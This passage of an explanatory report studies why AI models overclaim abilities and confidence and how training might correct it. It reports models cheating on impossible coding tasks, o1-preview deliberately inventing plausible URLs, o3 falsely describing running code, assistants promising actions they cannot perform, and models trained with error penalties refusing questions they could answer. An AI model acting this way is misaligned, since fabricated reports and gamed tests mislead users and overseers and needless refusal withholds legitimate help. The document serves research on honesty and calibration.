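Instructions that forbid a behaviour have had some effect. *Section 4a*, part of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on impossible coding problems, where a model can appear to succeed only by cheating. An instruction not to cheat reduced Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 37.5% to 20%, and the older Opus 4.6's from 45% to 37.5%. Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also has a section on impossible tasks, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos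 5.2*.

OpenAI also noted, in explaining how it made GPT-5 less prone to flattery, that system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) are easy to change but affect a model's output less than further training does. The same probably applies to implied abilities, since accepting a request is also a trained habit.

An inaccurate list could make matters worse. Anthropic found that when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it complied more often than other recent Claude models with system prompts that asked it to assert things it knew to be false. If the instructions for a runners' app still describe a timer that the developer has removed, a model might offer to time a run even if its other input indicates that the timer is gone. If the instructions instead leave out a working timer, the model would deny having one.

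A developer can measure how much a list helps by testing four versions of the instructions:

1. no information about tools
2. a list of the available tools
3. the same list, with a sentence about what the model can't do
4. the list and the sentence, with an instruction to name the tools a task needs before accepting it

Each version would receive the same requests, half of them possible. If the model admits that it can't help with far more of the impossible requests under the third version than under the second, without declining more of the possible ones, the extra sentence is worth keeping. The fourth version uses the planner's job from Cheng and colleagues' experiment but needs only one model. Some requests should test limits that the sentence doesn't mention, because a model told that it can't set alarms might still promise to send an email.

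### Whether the model had the information

A model may invent a result because it has no information that it lacks a tool, or it may have this information and ignore it. In the second case, its input or written reasoning contradicts its reply. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the instructions for the voice model that promised Husk a time, so that model may not have had the information.

Futurism's *Scheming AI* describes a 2024 case in which a user asked o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, for references with links. Its reasoning included "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". The user would have seen only the list of links. Better information about the model's tools wouldn't have helped, because its reasoning already included the correct limit.

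Halstead and Westover report similar behaviour from o3-mini. They asked it for the output of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They argue that requests like this, which exceed what a model can do, frequently reveal intentional deception in its reasoning. They add that when a model shows no reasoning, it can be unclear whether the cause is deception, flattery or a plain error.

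Longer observation has produced less evidence of intent to deceive. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* found many self-serving falsehoods from 16 models in the AI Village, each run for dozens to hundreds of hours. The AI Village is a public project in which agents with their own computers work together over long periods. The observers had not noticed any case in which a model's reasoning expressed an intention to lie and the model then lied. This is compatible with Halstead and Westover's finding, because they chose requests that tended to provoke deception.

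If the reasoning contains no such statement, the model may still have had the information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but often don't abstain when it isn't. Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

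Some of o3's claims about running code may also have an innocent explanation. Transluce pointed out that when a user asked a follow-up question, the model's input no longer included its reasoning from earlier turns. If the user asked how it had found a number, the model had no record of its method, and a made-up account of running Python was a likely continuation. That could explain false accounts given in later turns, but not a claim in the first reply to have run code.

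Changing a model's role can reveal an ability that its replies don't show. Qwen3.5-122B attempted most of the impossible tasks when it worked alone, but as a planner it stopped nearly all of them. It could evidently detect that a tool was missing when its role required it to check.

Cases are hardest to classify when the evidence is in the model's input but not in its reasoning. Suppose the ferry search returns an error, the agent makes six more tool calls on other parts of the trip, and then reports that the 18:10 ferry is running on time. It may have ignored the error or lost track of it. The evaluator can rerun the last step with the error message repeated just before the final reply. If the agent now reports that the search failed, it had probably lost track of the error, and the application could fix that by repeating unresolved errors. If it still reports that the ferry is running,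 repeating the error isn't enough to correct the problem.

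## How training rewards overclaiming and how the reward can be changed

The way developers score an assistant's replies in training encourages overclaiming in two ways. People tend to give higher scores to replies that sound sure, and many automatic checks give zero to both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance.

### Why raters reward a confident tone

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict their judgments. The assistant then trains on the reward model's scores, because people can't read every reply it produces in training. If raters mistake confidence for accuracy, the reward model can learn the same mistake and pass it on to the assistant.

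In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score replies for overall quality and another to mark particular kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then instructed models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, hid the instruction from the crowdworkers, and checked a sample of the replies for errors themselves. The crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive replies.

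Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Part of that correlation may be justified, since a good reply has more reason to sound sure. The instruction to be cautious changed the tone, but it also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the main comparison of error rates excluded refusals.

Their list of errors included offering to do something the model can't, such as making a phone call. These errors were too rare to include in the experiment on tone, perhaps because the requests were for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Raters would also have trouble catching some of these offers, because they judge a reply before they could see whether the model did what it implied. For example, if a user asks for an alarm and the model replies "Sleep well!", the rater finishes before the alarm is due to ring.

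### How reward models learn the same preference

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence by adding a random confidence score to the end of each reply. Reward models consistently scored the same reply higher when it ended with a confidence of 7 to 10 than when it ended with 0 to 3, whether people had originally preferred or rejected that reply. After RLHF, assistants mostly stated confidence near the top of the scale, while earlier versions of the same models used a wider range.

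Newer reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark, comparing "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they were hedged. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. An assistant trained on such scores could lose points for an honest hedge even when its answer was right. In September 2026, *BiasReducer* was still testing reward models for a preference for assertive language that doesn't reflect correctness.

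Formatting also has a strong effect, but people share much of the preference for it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies to change one feature at a time, for instance by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list. The models they tested favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. On structure, reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of human judges in only about 15% of cases. In a sample of the data used to train those reward models, people had chosen the structured reply in 65.5% of the pairs where only one reply was structured. A list isn't an overclaim in itself, but training that favours lists everywhere will also lead a model to produce tables of ticked items for contracts it can't review.

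Reward models now differ in how they respond to length. Fein and colleagues had a model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. An older reward model favoured the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised them and became more likely to choose a short wrong answer.

There is less evidence about whether training rewards readiness to attempt a task. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) comes closest, but the feature it lists as able to raise a score is a stylistic one, the exclamation mark, as in "Sure!". To test readiness directly, a researcher would need to compare the scores for "Sure, I'll wake you at four!" and "I can't set alarms" as replies from a model that has no alarm.

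A biased reward model doesn't always produce an overconfident assistant. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on the scores of one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. The Llama model's stated confidence did not change. It rose only when the researchers subtracted points for long replies, which also made the model less accurate on open-ended trivia. The correction for length therefore caused overclaiming, so any test of a correction has to check for this side effect.

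Customers can create the same pressure as paid raters. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models wrote sales pitches for real products and were trained on the pitches that simulated customers preferred. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% for a Qwen model and from 2.28% to 2.41% for a Llama model. These rates are small, and they don't show that misrepresentation made the pitches sell better. The Qwen model's rate rose more, but its new pitches beat the old ones only 50.08% of the time, compared with 56.26% for the Llama model's.

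### Why guessing pays when a wrong answer costs nothing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace some wrong answers to pretraining, because facts such as a stranger's birthday follow no pattern that a model could learn. They argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead, but the usual grading doesn't reward that answer.

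Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

"I don't know" scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero. A model with a 1% chance of guessing the birthday correctly should guess.

Now suppose a wrong answer loses *c* points. Answering then raises the expected score only when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), as in the points game for measuring reliance.

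The grader can put this threshold at a chosen level *t* by setting the penalty *c* to *t*/(1 − *t*). Then 1 + *c* equals 1/(1 − *t*), so *c*/(1 + *c*) equals *t*.

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but that would put the threshold at two-thirds.) If a model has an 80% chance of being right, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline.

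The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a test has 60 questions on which both models have a 95% chance of being right and 40 on which they have a 30% chance. One model answers everything, and the other declines the hard questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all 100 | 69 | 31 | 69 | −24 |
| Answers only the 60 easier ones | 57 | 3 | 57 | 48 |

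A developer choosing between a model that guesses when unsure and one that abstains would release the guesser if they went by the ordinary score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". They want test designers to add penalties for wrong answers to those benchmarks and state the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions, since a new test of honesty would have little influence while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing. OpenAI's ranking of outcomes already departs from right-or-wrong grading by placing abstention above a wrong answer.

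One of the nine benchmarks is SWE-bench, where an agent repairs software and passes if its patch satisfies the tests. A failed patch and an honest "I couldn't fix this" both score 0, so the argument applies to long tasks as well as trivia. It better explains why models attempt tasks they may fail than why they sound confident, because a grader that checks only the final answer gives "54" and "probably 54" the same point.

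On an impossible task, *p* is exactly zero, so attempting and declining tie. But the model's score depends on the chance that the grader marks its answer right, which isn't always the chance that the answer is right. Kalai and colleagues note that when language models do the grading, they may occasionally mark a bluff as correct. Under right-or-wrong grading, even a 1% chance of this gives an invented result a higher expected score than an admission. A habit of attempting everything could also carry over to impossible tasks because training rarely penalized it on possible ones.

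A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. A model that estimates a 60% chance of being right on every question would decline all of them at a 75% confidence threshold, including those it would have got right.

### How chat training affects confidence in the model's own answers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six open-weight models before and after the training that makes them assistants. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this training raised the average expected calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19, although it made the models slightly more accurate. Formatting the questions as a chat raised the error further, to 0.22. The comparison doesn't show how much of the training's effect came from human ratings, right-or-wrong grading or imitation of written examples.

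The chat format matters partly because models are more confident in text it marks as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports an average increase in confidence of 16 to 27 points, depending on whether confidence was read from the model's word probabilities or the model was asked for a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the increase was 8 to 22 points.

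Flattery would have the opposite effect, making a model favour the user's answer. The researchers suggest that the model treats having produced an answer as a reason to trust it. In the main test, however, they presented each of the four options in turn as the model's answer, so the model might never have given most of them itself. The gap was usually smaller on mathematics problems and open-ended questions, where the averages ranged from 8 to 20 points.

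Presenting the answer as the user's reduces this overconfidence without retraining, but doesn't remove it. The four options are mutually exclusive, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Even when the options were presented as the user's, the average total ranged from 135% to 243%, depending on how the researchers asked.

### Correcting the reward model

One remedy is to keep RLHF but correct the reward model's scores. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model on replies with confidence scores attached, so that it favoured high confidence in replies people had preferred and low confidence in replies they had rejected. On a set of school mathematics problems, a Llama model trained with the corrected rewards had an expected calibration error (ECE) 6.44 points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than one trained in the usual way.

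This method needs no reference answers, but it matches confidence to what people prefer, which may not be what is true. People can reject a true reply because it is dull or prefer a false one because it is assertive, and the reward model would then learn to match confidence to those mistaken preferences.

Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts each score afterwards:

adjusted score = *r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5)

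Here *r* is the reward model's score for the reply without its confidence statement, *m* is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the score of an above-average reply and lowers that of a below-average one. This also reduced calibration error in Leng and colleagues' tests. But the formula is linear in *s*, so the best policy is to state either 0 or 1. A model can therefore learn when to sound sure, but not to state intermediate confidence accurately. If a reply has a 60% chance of scoring one point above average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below, the model's expected score is highest when it states 100% confidence rather than 60%.

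Fein and colleagues recorded each reward model's internal activity, the long list of numbers it computes from a reply, for hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers. They averaged the activity for each version and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction associated with hedging. They then removed the activity along that direction before the model computed its score. The bias against hedges became smaller in all five models. After the correction, each model tended to score a direct answer higher on questions where it had originally ranked the right answer first, and a hedged answer higher where it had ranked a wrong answer first. Simply favouring hedges everywhere wouldn't have produced that pattern.

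Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that labeled the needlessly wordy, vague or structured response as the worse one. The reward model's disagreement with human judges then fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gain is modest, and the method can't remove a bias that raters share because it still treats human preferences as the standard.

### RLCR: rewarding an honest probability

When a developer has an answer key, the reward doesn't need to depend on anyone's impression. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a probability that the answer was right. They call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score, the squared error of the stated probability:

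reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

In this formula, *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated probability. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is:

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²]

The expression in square brackets is the expected Brier score, which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Subtracting it from *p* leaves:

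*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The first term doesn't depend on the stated probability *q*, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so a model gets the highest average reward by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 90% earns 0.27.

An honest model's expected reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. This depends on the point for correctness. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could write nonsense, state a probability of 0%, and get the best possible score of 0, while an honest 60% answer would get an average of −0.24. The logarithmic rule also rewards honest probabilities, but it wouldn't work in place of the Brier penalty because its penalty can be too large. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19,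 which is lower than the 0 a model would get for deliberate nonsense at 0%.

Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other datasets that covered trivia, science, mathematics and common sense:

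| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: AUROC | Other datasets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Right-or-wrong training reduced the model's calibration error on the kind of question it was trained on, because its accuracy rose towards its high stated confidence. Calibration got worse only on the other datasets. But the model's AUROC was 0.50 in both tests, so its stated probabilities did not help identify its mistakes. RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy.

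Most of the improvement in calibration came from changing the reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a probability lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

RLCR's results were more mixed when the training data was 15,000 mathematics problems. Calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, but AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a separate model trained only to predict the first one's mistakes. Training first on 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 but reduced accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the model had lost some of its earlier abilities.

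An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and on those questions the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. RLCR also doesn't teach a model to decline. An honest model's expected reward is never below zero, so it loses nothing by answering and stating a low probability that the answer is correct. The application then has to decide whether to show the answer.

RLCR mainly addresses the self-knowledge gap, because the probability appears in a separate field from the reply. A model could report 60% in that field and still write "Standard terms throughout" in the reply. Displaying the number might not help much, since the labels in Warren and colleagues' experiment changed people's ratings only a little.

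### LACIE: rewarding wording that a listener reads correctly

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trains a model on how a listener reacts to its answers. The method covers every way the model expresses confidence, including tone, detail and invented background such as "I remember seeing this movie on the big screen".

A model called the speaker wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A program removed the answer from each reply, so a second model, the listener, had to judge by the wording. The listener estimated the probability that it would accept the answer, and the researchers counted anything above the median of 0.66 as acceptance. They then compared each decision with the answer key. Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one tied for the best outcome, followed by rejecting a right answer and then accepting a wrong one. The researchers trained the speaker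 on about 14,000 pairs of replies to make the better reply in each pair more likely.

To test the result on people, the researchers asked five annotators to accept or reject answers that they were told came from a teammate in a trivia game. The researchers excluded questions whose answers the annotators already knew. Each model gave 37 right answers, and people accepted 31 from the original model and 30 from the trained one. Of the remaining replies, people accepted 32 of 42 from the original model but only 17 of 41 from the trained one. The trained model's wording was therefore a better guide to accuracy, though this finding rests on fewer than 80 questions per model.

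The habit carried over to a test built around popular misconceptions, where the share of truthful replies rose from 27% to 55% and the share of informative replies fell from 99% to 90%. The trained model also declined about 25% of trivia questions, up from 0.8% before training. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was broadly similar, and the original model had done poorly on the questions the trained model declined.

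The model trained with Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' method was sometimes unpleasantly confident. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave the right answer and added "Duh." A more serious risk is that a model trained this way might learn to imply experiences it never had, such as watching a film. The ranking used in training checks only whether the final answer is right, so a right answer supported by a made-up memory counts as a complete success if the listener accepts it. A developer adapting the method would need to penalise invented evidence separately.

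The method could work well for abilities because a listener can react to what a reply implies, even when the reply makes no explicit claim. In the alarm case, the listener would read "Sleep well!" and estimate the chance of being woken. If the listener then relied on the model, the reply would fall in the worst category. However, the listener in the published experiments judged only factual answers.

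### Fine-tuning hedges to match confidence

A developer can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, with replies whose hedges already match its confidence. To make these examples, a program estimates the model's intrinsic confidence by asking it each question many times, then adds a hedge to the replies that the model gives inconsistently. This requires no answer key, because the hedges describe the model's consistency rather than its accuracy.

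In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues cite work by Eikema and colleagues and name fine-tuning of this general kind as a promising way to make hedges reflect confidence. They mainly argue that the alternative, declining every doubtful question, withholds too many right answers. They simulated a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, similar to results for real models. Cutting the errors to 5% by declining questions meant withholding 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the model would still have withheld about 28%. Hedged answers would have let users see and check that information.

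The argument assumes that the user can use a hedge, but "I'll probably wake you" doesn't help someone who is about to fall asleep.

A model that uses "probably" in every answer can score well on the usual measure of faithfulness, so a developer should check that hedges appear more often on answers the model gives inconsistently. Fine-tuning might also give each hedge a more stable meaning if the training examples always paired it with the same range of agreement, such as "probably" with 60% to 80%. Developers would need to test whether that meaning holds in a new subject, since the meaning of hedges shifts between subjects in models without this training. The method will teach a model to sound certain about any mistake it makes consistently.

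### Confession training

Confession training rewards the model for an honest, separate report about its main reply, without trying to change the reply itself. For example, after finishing a job, the model might report that it skipped two of the customer comments it was supposed to read.

The reward for an honest report has to be separate from the reward for the job. Suppose a finished job earns 1 point and an honest report earns another. If admitting a shortcut cancels the point for the job, the model gains nothing by admitting it, and it gets both points if it conceals the shortcut and the grader misses it. If the model keeps the point for the job when it admits a shortcut, an honest report earns at least as much as a false one, provided the grader can usually tell them apart.

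Yona and colleagues cite Joglekar and colleagues (2025) as showing that developers can train models to confess to intentional safety violations, but that this ability doesn't transfer to hallucinations. They explain the difference by arguing that a model can't report an error it has no internal sign of. This is plausible for a wrong birthday, which the model can't distinguish from a right one, but it fits less well with evidence that models' internal activity often predicts mistakes better than their stated confidence does. Some of the failure could therefore come from the training rather than missing information.

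On this account, confessions should work best for claims about what the model did, which a grader can check against the log. An implied promise to wake the user is harder to correct this way, because a confession written after "Sleep well!" is useful only if the user reads it before falling asleep. It would be simpler for the model to say "I can't wake you" in the reply.

### Which methods work for tasks and abilities

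The published results for RLCR and LACIE, and the calibration results for Leng and colleagues' corrected reward models, come from questions whose answers a grader can check quickly. RLCR's questions often needed several steps of reasoning, but the model didn't use tools or take actions. These experiments support the methods for factual and mathematical answers, but they don't show that a model will predict whether its software repair will pass its tests, or detect that it has no timer.

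The most direct evidence on abilities comes from OpenAI, which trained GPT-5 on tasks it couldn't complete. GPT-5 did much better than o3 on those kinds of task, which is good evidence that such training helps, although the two models also differed in other ways. The improvement on an outside benchmark was much smaller, which suggests that developers should train models on each kind of limit that matters and not expect training on one to carry over to the others.

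The closest results on predicting success in longer tasks are in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, where agents reviewed graded records of their own past attempts. The method didn't change the model's training.

The RLCR formula doesn't depend on the length of the task. An agent could state a probability before starting a software repair, and *y* would be 1 if the patch passed its tests. On a task it can't do, the agent would earn 0 for stating 0% and about −0.90 for stating 95%, whereas right-or-wrong grading would give it the same score either way.

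A developer could also apply the penalty from the guessing problem to the agent's reports. The agent would get 1 point for a working patch, get 0 for honestly reporting failure, and lose 3 for falsely reporting success. It could attempt any task, but reporting success would raise its expected score only if its chance of having succeeded was above 75%. Declining every task would score 0, so the training set would need plenty of tasks that can be done to make declining a poor choice.

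That scheme works when the user sees a report before relying on the result. When the model agrees to do something later, such as waking the user, the user has only the agreement to rely on, so the penalty has to apply to the agreement. The grader would need to know which tools the model had, and to count a reply such as "Sleep well!" as a promise to wake the user.

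## How to judge whether a correction has worked

A model's average overclaim can fall without its replies becoming a better guide to what it can do. There are five common ways for this to happen, and each needs its own measurement:

| What the corrected model does | Why it looks like success | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges everything equally | Average confidence falls towards the success rate | Discrimination, and the change in confidence on successes and failures separately |
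| Refuses tasks it could do | It makes fewer false claims | The refusal rate on matched tasks that it can do |
| Sounds modest but acts as before | Its replies express more doubt | Whether its decisions follow its stated confidence |
| Learns the test's format | Its test scores improve | The same tasks in a new format |
| Improves on facts but not on tasks | Its calibration on questions improves | Held-out tasks that need tools or several steps |

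### Two models with the same average

Suppose a model reviews 100 contracts and gets 50 right. Readers give it a 90% chance of being right on 60 of the contracts, and it gets 35 of those right. They give it a 70% chance on the other 40, and it gets 15 of those right. Two developers each correct a copy of the model, and both copies still get the same 50 contracts right.

The uniform model sounds 20 points less sure about everything, so readers now put its chances of being right at 70% and 50%. The selective model sounds less sure mainly where it fails. Readers give it an 80% chance of being right on 55 contracts, of which it gets 45 right, and a 40% chance on the other 45, of which it gets 5 right.

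| | Original | Uniform model | Selective model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average conveyed confidence | 82% | 62% | 62% |
| Overclaim (points) | +32 | +12 | +12 |
| Average confidence on successes | 84% | 64% | 76% |
| Average confidence on failures | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Both models have the same average overclaim, and the uniform model has a slightly lower calibration error. Only discrimination shows the selective model's advantage. Pairing each of the 50 successes with each of the 50 failures gives 2,500 pairs. For the selective model, the success has the higher confidence in 1,800 pairs and the same confidence in 650. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (1,800 + 325)/2,500, or 0.85. The uniform model's AUROC stays at 0.60.

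Suppose a reader sends a contract to a solicitor whenever she gives the model's review less than a 60% chance of being correct. With the uniform model, she relies on 60 reviews, and 25 are wrong. With the selective model, she relies on 55, and 10 are wrong. With the original model, she could have matched the uniform model's result by relying only on the reviews she rated at 90%.

Uniformly lowering a model's confidence can be a reasonable correction if the model was overconfident but already had a high AUROC, such as 0.90. The evaluator should therefore look at the final AUROC as well as the change. The bug-hunting prompt that Kaddour and colleagues gave GPT-5.2-Codex produced a less useful uniform drop.

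### Refusing everything while the reward rises

Penalizing wrong answers in training can drive a model to refuse nearly everything, even as the training chart appears to show progress. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied training with Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and the model is right 60% of the time. Answering everything earns an average of −0.6 points per question, and refusing everything earns 0. The average reward therefore rises as the model refuses more, even if it also stops answering questions it has a 90% chance of getting right.

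A perfectly rational model would keep answering those. But if a shared tendency to answer affects all the questions, training on the doubtful ones can make the model answer the others less often too. Che and colleagues found that training changes this tendency in proportion to *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the probability of answering. The factor is 0.25 when *a* is 50% and about 0.01 when *a* is 1%, so a model that almost always refuses hardly changes. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but the same factor weakens that pull. Within ten training steps, models in live tests stopped answering questions they could still solve.

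Plotting the share of questions the model answers would show whether it has started refusing everything. So would testing it on matched pairs of possible and impossible requests, where a model that refuses everything scores zero.

### Doubt that doesn't change decisions

An evaluator can test whether a model acts on its stated confidence by comparing its decisions to answer or decline with the ones that confidence would justify. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* did this by telling models they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, but its decisions matched the rule only 26% of the time. Like the other models, it almost never declined to answer. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding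 made hardly any difference.

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) found a similar gap in some newer models. The paper asked twelve models questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. Adding a professional-looking panel of market indicators raised the share of replies that made a forecast from 6.5% to 54%, but the stated probabilities barely changed. A test of the probabilities alone would have missed this effect. The average also hid large differences between models, since four never made a forecast with any panel and three made forecasts regardless of the panel.

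The gap between models' stated probabilities and their decisions may be closing in the most capable models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) asked models for probabilities and decisions about kidney disease screening, a party game with hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. In the best models, one stated probability predicted the other responses more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined. Weaker models were much less consistent. But the probabilities were about events outside the model, and a model could be consistent about those and still accept tasks it predicts it will fail.

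### New formats and new kinds of task

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini to give accurate confidence scores. On new school mathematics problems, its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. They then showed it two questions and asked which one it was more likely to get right. Training on single questions brought no reliable improvement in these comparisons, and training on comparisons didn't improve the scores for single questions. A model that had learned something general about its own accuracy should have improved at both. Training on both formats worked better for GPT-4.1-mini, but it made Llama 3.1 70B worse at the comparisons.

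Aggarwal fine-tuned a small model to decline unknowable questions, using mostly invented cases about dice, coins, jars and timers. The model then declined all the original market questions and did well in three new subjects. But declining depended on a response format that left room to reason. With a rigid format, one version of the model answered all 48 unknowable questions and gave a probability for each.

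Tests can also contain accidental clues. In Aggarwal's new subjects, the word "will" appeared in every unknowable question and in no answerable one, so a program that declined every question containing "will" would have scored perfectly. Aggarwal noticed this and built another set in which the answerable questions also used "will". The model still declined only 2 of those 72 answerable questions.

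The evidence on whether corrections transfer between subjects is mixed. After Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on three subjects, its AUROC on legal questions rose only from 0.58 to 0.63, and its calibration error on a test of popular misconceptions worsened from 0.10 to 0.18. But *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model only on mathematics and found much better calibration on obscure facts. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that a separate program for correcting agents' confidence transferred best between tasks that require similar thinking, though training it on a varied collection of tasks also helped on an unfamiliar benchmark.

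Real tasks usually combine skills, and good estimates for each skill may not produce a good estimate for the whole task. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) gave 16 models 112 tasks that each drew on two subjects. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none completed more than 54% of the tasks. A contract review, for example, requires reading, legal knowledge and some arithmetic, so a developer who has tested a model on each of these separately still has to test it on contract reviews.

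### The cost of demanding few errors

A model can reduce its errors by declining to answer whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. If its right and wrong answers often have the same confidence, the threshold removes right answers along with wrong ones.

In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.71. It meant discarding about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, which they put at the top of the usual range for factual questions. The share of right answers discarded fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached 0.95.

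These figures still understate the share of wrong answers a user would see, because the 5% is a share of all questions, including the ones the model declines. Of 100 questions, the simulated model starts with 75 right and 25 wrong. After errors are cut to 5%, it gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and declines the other 59. About one in eight of the answers a user sees is still wrong. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would give 54 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about one in twelve would be wrong.

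A customer who asks for "95% accuracy" probably means that only one in twenty of the answers given should be wrong. Yona and colleagues don't report what share of its right answers a model would have to discard to meet that standard, but the confidence distributions in their appendix imply about 97% for the first model. The exact figure depends especially on how many wrong answers get the highest confidence.

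For this reason they want researchers to plot the whole curve of right answers against errors instead of reporting a single point. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single point can mislead. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. Another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes far fewer errors, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% it was surest about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at the same coverage (the share of questions answered).

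### Abstain, hedge or improve the model

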